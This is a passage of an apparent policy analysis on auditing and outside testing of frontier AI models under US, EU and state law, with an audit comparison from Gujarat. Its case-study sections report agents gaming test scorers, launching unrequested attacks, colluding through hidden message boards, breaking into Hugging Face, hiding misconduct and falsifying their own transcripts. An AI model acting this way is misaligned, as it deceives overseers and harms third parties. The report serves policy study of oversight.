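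The outsider's task is narrower than it may sound. Under the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is an audit of the company, and the company decides what those measures are intended to do. A filter designed to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon could therefore meet the standard.

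Each company also picks its own assessor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The assessor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four promises involves sending the report to the government or the public. Two months earlier, the administration had been considering something stronger, an independent regulator for AI models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report.

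Technology auditors have complained about the missing rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect the public, and protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. Both writers have a commercial interest, since strict rules would keep out some of their competitors. But they are right that, without a minimum standard, an auditor can win business by asking fewer questions.

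After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the Accord's signers had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards exist. If they helped to write the standards, they would be checking their own work, which California's AB 1405 forbids.

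These dates make the Accord easier to monitor, because anyone can ask a company in January whom it has hired. But the Accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump told reporters it was morally binding. A company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine under the Accord. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

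### Government testers who work by agreement

A government can have information that developers and private assessors are not allowed to see. For example, the facts needed to judge a model's explanation of how to build part of a nuclear weapon may be classified. The Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in such areas, because developers may lack the data or expertise. Officials with security clearances can also compare a model's abilities with what spies and hackers are known to be attempting, and they do not depend on the developer for their next contract.

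The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. The agreements can provide deep access, since the institute has tested models with their filters switched off. But they can also end, and a developer that wanted to hide a problem could offer less access to its next model.

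The US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under President Joe Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. CAISSI tests models and their safeguards, and in October it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

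CAISSI also helps to develop new tests, but it does so with private outsiders. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which Scale AI produced in partnership with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models still answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

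The June order gave CAISSI a small role in federal testing. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, and the agencies in charge only have to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through CAISSI's parent institute.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make testing compulsory instead of leaving it to agreement. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, the senators argue that AI's risks are growing "unchecked and underreported".

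Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part, regardless of revenue. The department could request the model's code, training data, weights and design details. It would offer classified tests, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that refused to take part or hand over the material could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

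However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the tests went badly. The programme is partly a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

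The senators therefore accept deep scrutiny of dangerous models. Their bill would let officials demand the weights, which the EU's Code does not list among the things evaluators should receive. They disagree with supporters of private evaluation about who should do the work, but only in part, because the bill also requires the department to arrange classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible". Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already allows both government and third-party evaluation.

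The bill has made little progress. The senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee that day, which was still the latest action listed in June 2026 (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). In September 2026 its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and Trump dismissed the need for regulation.

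Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### What a government tester may lack or want

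CAISSI's recent history is the best argument against relying on government alone. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since. More money and staff could solve this problem, and OpenAI is among those asking for both. Until CAISSI has them, a law that sent it every large model would produce long queues or shallow tests.

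A government programme would also be an attractive target, because the Energy Department could end up with the weights of several companies' best models. One successful break-in could then do more damage than a leak from any single developer. Security clearances make dishonest employees less likely but do not prevent technical mistakes.

Governments also have interests of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. An agency that both spies and defends might prefer to keep a model's hacking skill secret if it could use that skill itself. In June, Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and officials eager to use a model may not look hard for reasons to delay it.

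Political pressure is a more immediate concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Members of Congress had already asked in August why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. By contrast, the UK institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra.

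The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written to strengthen the June order, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same caution applies to the institutions that test AI. If officials conduct the only deep test and classify the results, the public has to trust the government as it previously had to trust the developer. The third-party assessments in the Risk Evaluation Act could provide a check, since private experts with clearances could repeat some tests without spreading the model widely. But a busy or unwilling department could use the words "to the extent feasible" to skip these assessments.

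## Whether the legal duties follow danger

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a more dangerous model deserves closer scrutiny, including the Frontier Model Forum, which would leave the details to developers. A law can ensure this only if its criteria cover the dangerous models and its duties increase with the danger.

### The EU's threshold and its two corrections

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

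The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. For many language models, a developer can multiply the number of parameters (the learned numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens would need about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

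The count includes fine-tuning and any compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer throws away. It leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. The developer's estimate may be off by 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

*Article 52*, which the European Commission has posted online, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so the guidelines call for them to estimate whether they will meet the threshold before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a large model before anyone can test it.

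The developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It has to show, with evidence such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced, and it cannot rely on its safeguards to show this. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

This exception depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models, which is different from how dangerous it is. The European Commission says the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" will change as models improve. Suppose the best models of 2026 could help an amateur make a pathogen. A new model with the same ability might be far behind the best models of 2029, so its developer could ask for an exemption even though the pathogen would be just as deadly.

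The second correction lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, the amount of training data and the number of business users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

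### The American double trigger

California, New York and Illinois apply two tests. The first is whether a company has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. The law firm Orrick's commentary *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's count includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The second is whether the company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets both tests is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

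New York's original act covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose computing costs exceeded $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A young company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue could have faced the act's full duties under the original text, but is now exempt from most of them.

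Neither test measures what a model can do. The states leave that to large developers, each of which must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous.

### Tiers that developers write

The EU's Code is more specific about how developers should set risk tiers. According to Samwald and colleagues, the tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one the model has not yet reached. The developer must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

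For cyberattacks, a developer might define one tier as a model that can repeat published attacks, the next as one that can break into a defended network with an expert's help, and the last as one that can do so unaided. A model that reached a new tier would need stronger safeguards. The Code does not require the developer to tie deeper outside testing to any tier, although the tiers would be the obvious basis for it.

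### Five models under four sets of rules

Five imaginary models illustrate the differences. All of them produce text, and their developers operate in all four jurisdictions and have signed the EU's Code. One developer trained both Model A and Model E, and the other developers have trained no other large models.

| Model | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
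| **A:** 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $20 billion | Independent evaluators test it before release, and others get free access afterwards | Nobody is let in; the developer publishes a framework and a report | Nobody; much as in California | An auditor inspects the company's records every year |
| **B:** 2 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $200 million | As for A | Nobody; the developer publishes a basic report | Nobody | Nobody; no audit |
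| **C:** 4 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue $2 billion | As for A, unless the Commission accepts that C is not among the most advanced models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **D:** 8 × 10^24 FLOP, revenue $2 billion, strong cyberattack skills | Nobody, unless the Commission designates it; then as for A | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **E:** successor to A, with no higher scores | Possibly nobody, if E counts as "similarly safe or safer" | Nobody; the developer publishes a new report | Nobody; much as in California | The same yearly audit of the company |

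The EU column assumes that developers can find qualified evaluators, and it leaves out the Commission's own optional evaluations.

California does not require even the developer of Model A to admit an outside evaluator. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four kinds of document that the law requires, all of which the company writes itself.

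The revenue test exempts Model B's developer, so no US state requires it to be audited. Yet training Model B used two-thirds as much compute as training Model A and five times as much as training Model C. Small companies are usually exempted because of the cost. But the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues priced, at $300,000 to $600,000, would take 0.15% to 0.3% of this company's yearly revenue, which is hardly a reason to exempt a frontier developer. The most demanding audits, at several million dollars a year, would be harder for it to absorb, but a lighter audit would make more sense for companies like this one than none. The Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, has no revenue test, so it would cover Model B.

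Model C has a reasonable chance of getting an exemption in the EU. The European Commission considers both a model's test scores and how far it exceeds the threshold, and A's training used 7.5 times as much compute as C's. If the Commission refuses, C's developer has to bring in outside testers in the EU but has no duties under the three US states' laws.

Model D is the only one of the five models that the example describes as dangerous, but no law automatically gives outsiders access to it. In the EU it counts as a general-purpose model because its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Its developer must therefore publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright, but neither duty would reveal the model's hacking skills.

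The Commission would first have to notice D. It might hear from a researcher who tried the model after release, or from the scientific panel, but by then criminals could be using it. Strong cyber skills also might not be enough for designation, which requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, because D might be mediocre at everything else. The classified cyber tests under Trump's June order are meant for models like D, but D's developer could decline to take part.

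### If Model D learned from a larger model

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, often called its parent. Suppose D acquired its skills this way. Under the Commission's guidelines, D's developer does not have to count the compute used to train the parent, but must count the compute used to generate the parent's outputs unless those outputs are publicly accessible.

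That could change D's status. If the 8 × 10^24 FLOP covers only D's own training, D is 2 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, a parent with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce one token. If the parent generated slightly more than a trillion tokens of private answers, D would cross the threshold and its developer would have to admit outside evaluators.

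Lawyers disagree about whether the compute used to train the original model counts when deciding if a distilled version is a general-purpose model. The annex to the guidelines lists that compute among the things a developer can leave out. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines as including it, which looks wrong if D learned from another company's model.

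It is more plausible that D shares its parent's legal duties if the same developer built both, because D might then count as a version of its parent. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

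Distillation would probably not change how California and Illinois classify D, since their definitions count the compute used on the model itself. If D's developer had also trained a parent model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the company would be a large frontier developer and would need the yearly audit in Illinois. But the auditor could leave D out, because the company's framework only has to cover its frontier models.

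It is less clear whether New York's act covers D. The original act covered models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. National Law Review, writing before the amendment passed, expected the amended act to keep covering them, but MultiState reports that the final act uses California's definition of covered models, which suggests that it no longer does. Even if the act does cover D, the developer would have to publish documents about it but would not have to let outsiders test it.

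### Which duties grow above the threshold

The Illinois audit is a threshold duty: once it applies, it does not increase with the model's danger. If the developer of Model A trained a successor ten times larger that could take over a power grid, the auditor would still come once a year and check whether the company had followed the state's rules and its own framework. The requirements to publish reports in California and New York also stay the same as danger rises, although a developer with more alarming results would have more to report.

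A company can choose, but is not obliged, to take on duties that increase with a model's risk. If it promises in its framework to bring in outside hackers once a model reaches a certain tier, the Illinois auditor can check whether it did so, and California can penalise the company if it did not.

The Code goes further. Besides its principle of proportionality and its "as appropriate" access, which can both grow with a model's danger, several of its other provisions can deepen:

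- Developers run light tests throughout a model's life. If the results are worrying, they must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one, which would normally bring in outside evaluators.
- The more a developer relies on a particular safeguard to call a model safe, the more thoroughly the tests must attack that safeguard. A developer that admits its model can write working attack programs, but says that a filter blocks them, needs a much harder test of the filter than a developer whose model cannot write them.
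- A developer whose own security experts are not good enough should get regular security reviews from outsiders, "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".
- The person who assures the company's board that its risk management works should have help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The last two provisions amount to a weak form of company audit, which gets much less attention than the Code's rules on model testing.

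All of these provisions depend on someone's judgement, starting with the developer's. The principle of proportionality specifically mentions the level of detail in documents and reports, so a developer could claim to respect it by writing a longer report while giving evaluators the same access as before. The AI Office can object, but the Commission has said that it will take the immaturity of outside evaluators into account when it enforces the rules. That is fair to companies in the early years, but it also makes the Office less likely to insist on the deepest access soon.

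In the example, the Code therefore allows closer outside scrutiny of A than of C without guaranteeing it. It makes the clearest difference at the bottom of the scale, where E may need no outside testing because it adds no danger. A rule that linked each tier to a minimum level of access would also make the duty stricter at the top, provided that the developer could not define the tiers so that its models never reached them.

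### Why legislators still use compute and revenue

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible triggers into four types: the developer's properties, such as its size; the resources used to make the model; the model's own properties, such as its score on a hacking test; and its impact, such as how many businesses use it. A threshold based on the developer's revenue would cover Models A, C, D and E but not B. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover A, B and probably E. The revenue threshold would cover D only because its developer is large, whereas the hacking test would cover it because of its dangerous skills.

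The report starts from the principle that a trigger should match the purpose of the law, which seems to favor the hacking test. But it also describes practical problems with that test, which explain why legislators keep choosing compute as the trigger.

A developer knows before training how much compute it will use, but it can run a hacking test only once the model exists, and it learns how many businesses depend on the model only after release. A law cannot sensibly require care over the training data if nobody knows until after training that the law applies.

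People also have to agree on how to measure the quantity. Methods for measuring compute are fairly well established, but experts still disagree about which danger tests to trust. Finally, someone other than the developer should be able to check the result. The report describes an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which can lead most of them to conclude that it does not. The firm that supplies the computers can check a compute figure, and an outsider can repeat a danger test, but only if the developer provides access to the model.

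Revenue is even easier to verify, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold also spares start-ups from hiring compliance staff before they have customers. The California report accepts this reasoning for laws that aim to protect small firms, but advises against using the usual measures of company size for frontier AI. A small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek showed, and a size test can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California later adopted a revenue test anyway, combined with a compute threshold. The compute threshold excludes companies that are only experimenting, since a supermarket chain will not train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but the combined test still misses small companies that build influential models.

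The case against using compute as the threshold is strongest for models like D. By the Commission's formula and its assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 5,000 of these chips could train D in about 37 days, which is within reach of many companies. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If developers halved it every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029, below the American threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 in 2031, below the European one too. The real rate may be faster or slower, but with any steady improvement, developers will eventually be able to produce dangerous abilities with less compute than a fixed threshold.

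The EU is better prepared for this because the Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new act of Parliament. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. Legislators can act in time only if somebody notices such a model, but the law does not require its developer to tell the state anything.

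Lowering the threshold would mean evaluating more models, and there are already too few good evaluators. The number of additional models is hard to estimate because developers often keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the companies can count exactly how many models are above each threshold. The EU should come closest to an exact count, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

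Like Heim and Koessler, the California report would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. Legislators could do this by requiring every developer above a low threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, to run a short set of standard danger tests. Only models with high scores would then need outside evaluators. This would catch D and take most developers a few days. A dishonest developer could still run the tests badly, so the regulator would need the right to repeat some of them.

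### Models that stay inside the company

A powerful model can be dangerous before its release. A company can use it internally for months to write software or train the next model, and in that time the model could escape the company's controls or someone could steal it.

The AI Act deals awkwardly with models that have not yet reached the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. If a developer intends to sell a model, the European Commission treats the main training run as the start of the model's life and expects the developer to assess and reduce its risks from then on. The legal basis for this is much weaker if the developer never intends to sell the model.

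The Code requires more of its signatories, who commit not to continue developing or using a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They must also protect unreleased weights against theft, including theft by the model itself. But because the Code ties its full assessment to release, outside evaluators will normally see an unreleased model only if the developer finds the results of its own light tests worrying enough to start that assessment early.

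The American states cover internal use more directly. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that California requires a large developer's framework to govern its internal use of frontier models, and the company sends the state regular summaries of the risks. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, wording that does not require a public release.

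If the developer of Model A keeps it inside the company for a year and uses it to help build Model E, no outsider has a clear right to test Model A in any of the four jurisdictions. From 2028, the Illinois auditor will at least be able to read the records and ask whether the company followed its own rules on internal use, so on this point the audit covers more than the EU's testing duty.

The revenue test narrows these duties further. A laboratory that is funded by investors and does not release its best model may earn almost nothing. Illinois would then not require it to have an audit, and California would not require it to submit summaries of internal risk, however dangerous the model became.

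## Whether outside assessors find what developers miss

A law that requires developers to let in outside assessors rests on the assumption that the assessors will learn something the developer does not know or has not admitted. Several groups examined frontier models closely in 2026, though always with the developer's consent. Other fields have compulsory audits, and economists have run a randomised trial of one such system, for polluting factories in India.

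### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, corrupting software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside Astra's assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that the victims were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

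OpenAI's published results had suggested the opposite. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful unauthorised steps in browsing and office work, such as making unapproved transactions or getting around controls. Socket cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra drew 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol drew 73. In the same simulation, however, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

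Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave well on office tasks and badly during a hacking exercise. An assessor who only repeated the office tests would probably have got the same good results. AISI found something different because it tested the model in a different setting. OpenAI may have seen similar behaviour in its own cyber tests, but anyone who read only its safety overview would have expected the newer model to behave better.

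However, the figures in this comparison count completed attacks, so they don't separate a model's willingness to attack from its skill. A model that was no more willing to attack but much more skilled would also have completed more attacks, and Irregular found that Astra succeeded on 30% of medium-difficulty hacking challenges, twice Sol's rate. The tests were also less useful to the public because AISI's results came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began the rollout.

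AISI had already seen Sol exceed its instructions in July, while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack practice. It ran seven models on them 122 times in all, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. According to OpenAI, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI considers it a possible cause that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, so the finding may partly reflect how the test was set up. OpenAI also learned little new from it, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month.

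### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR does not state in its report how long the testing took.

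The result depended on how METR scored cheating. On some tasks, Sol exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the problem. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

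The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. By comparison, METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes. On the most important safety question, METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

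OpenAI already knew about much of the bad behaviour and had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. METR mainly added a comparison with other models. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It also told the public that a headline number would be unreliable, which a company preparing a launch has less reason to volunteer.

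METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. On 26 June, the date of METR's report, OpenAI's agents found a way to gain full administrator access to an internal software store, which they were already using to leave one another messages. OpenAI later said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but METR's report does not mention them.

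This shows how little a competent outside test of a model may reveal about what the same model is doing elsewhere in the company. It does not make METR careless. METR warned in its report that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The Hugging Face investigation

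Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to disclose it, on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. The three took no payment from OpenAI, though it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

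The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared place to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

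Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments. In any audit that relies on logs, including those Illinois will require, entries like these could mislead the auditor even if the company is honest.

OpenAI knew about the attack before the outside investigators arrived, but did not yet fully understand it. Its own inquiry was still running, and its understanding changed alongside theirs. The investigators helped to explain the incident, and OpenAI's later report drew partly on their work. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of them, says the work began a week before OpenAI spoke about the incident at the Black Hat security conference.

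The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Each return visit led to substantial revisions. To check whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A report written after two days would have been much worse, and readers might not have known that.

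Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues caught several of the agents' errors, expect they missed others, and cannot rule out that Sol deliberately misled them. They could not query the unreleased model that powered the other 95%.

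OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's internal inquiry or its planned repairs. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the repairs would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

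### What the voluntary cases imply for a mandate

OpenAI consented to all of these examinations, so they are weak evidence about companies that would refuse. Those companies may have more to hide, in which case assessors would find more under a mandate than the voluntary cases suggest. Brundage and colleagues note that only a few developers take part in outside assessments and that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

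Requiring evaluations by law could also reduce the help that assessors now get from developers. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the Hugging Face investigators in some depth, and the company raised its usage limits so they could work faster. A law can require a developer to hand over transcripts, but it cannot easily make a busy engineer explain which ones are missing, so an unwilling company could supply everything on the list and still leave the assessor confused.

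On balance, the cases support a mandate that requires more than a short test before launch. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed. But the most serious failure of 2026 happened inside a company while its models were taking tests, and a product evaluation had missed it. An outside assessor would have needed to see the company's internal activity to notice it earlier.

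The law should also cover what happens after an accident. A commenter on a forum copy of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argues that legislators should consider compulsory investigations once an incident passes a set severity. These would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of American air crashes. This is a good idea because a company is least likely to volunteer for scrutiny after its most embarrassing accidents.

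### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Requiring inspections by law creates a problem when the company being inspected hires the inspector. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories pay for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all privately agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards that would look respectable in an AI law. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and each team could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors charged an average of 24,000 rupees, and doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost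 about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

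- *Assignment.* The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- *Payment.* A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- *Back-checking.* Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
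- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory met the pollution standard, and suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

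Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, in which the factory could not choose or pay them and someone might repeat their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. They have other evidence that pay for accuracy helped, and they explain why the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody back-checked the readings, a factory could bribe an assigned auditor. And an assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements would have little choice but to skip some.

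Illinois has adopted none of these four parts. California's AB 1405 restricts auditors' ties with their clients but still lets the clients choose and pay them. Gujarat had similar rules before the trial, and many of its auditors still lied.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but the incentive to please a client does not depend on what the client makes. Losing a client would hurt an AI auditor more than a factory auditor, because AI auditors will have a handful of clients instead of hundreds. AI auditors may still turn out to be more honest, because their few clients will be famous and one exposed lie could ruin an auditor.

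The larger obstacle to copying Gujarat is that two competent teams testing the same model may get different results, whereas two competent engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. METR alone got results from 11.3 to more than 270 hours for the same model, depending on how it treated cheating. If a back-checker scored cheating differently from the auditor, an honest auditor would look like a fraud and might lose money. Regulators would first have to specify the scoring rules, the version of the model and the amount of computing power. Back-checks would work sooner on simpler claims, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported.

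### Hiring tools and online platforms

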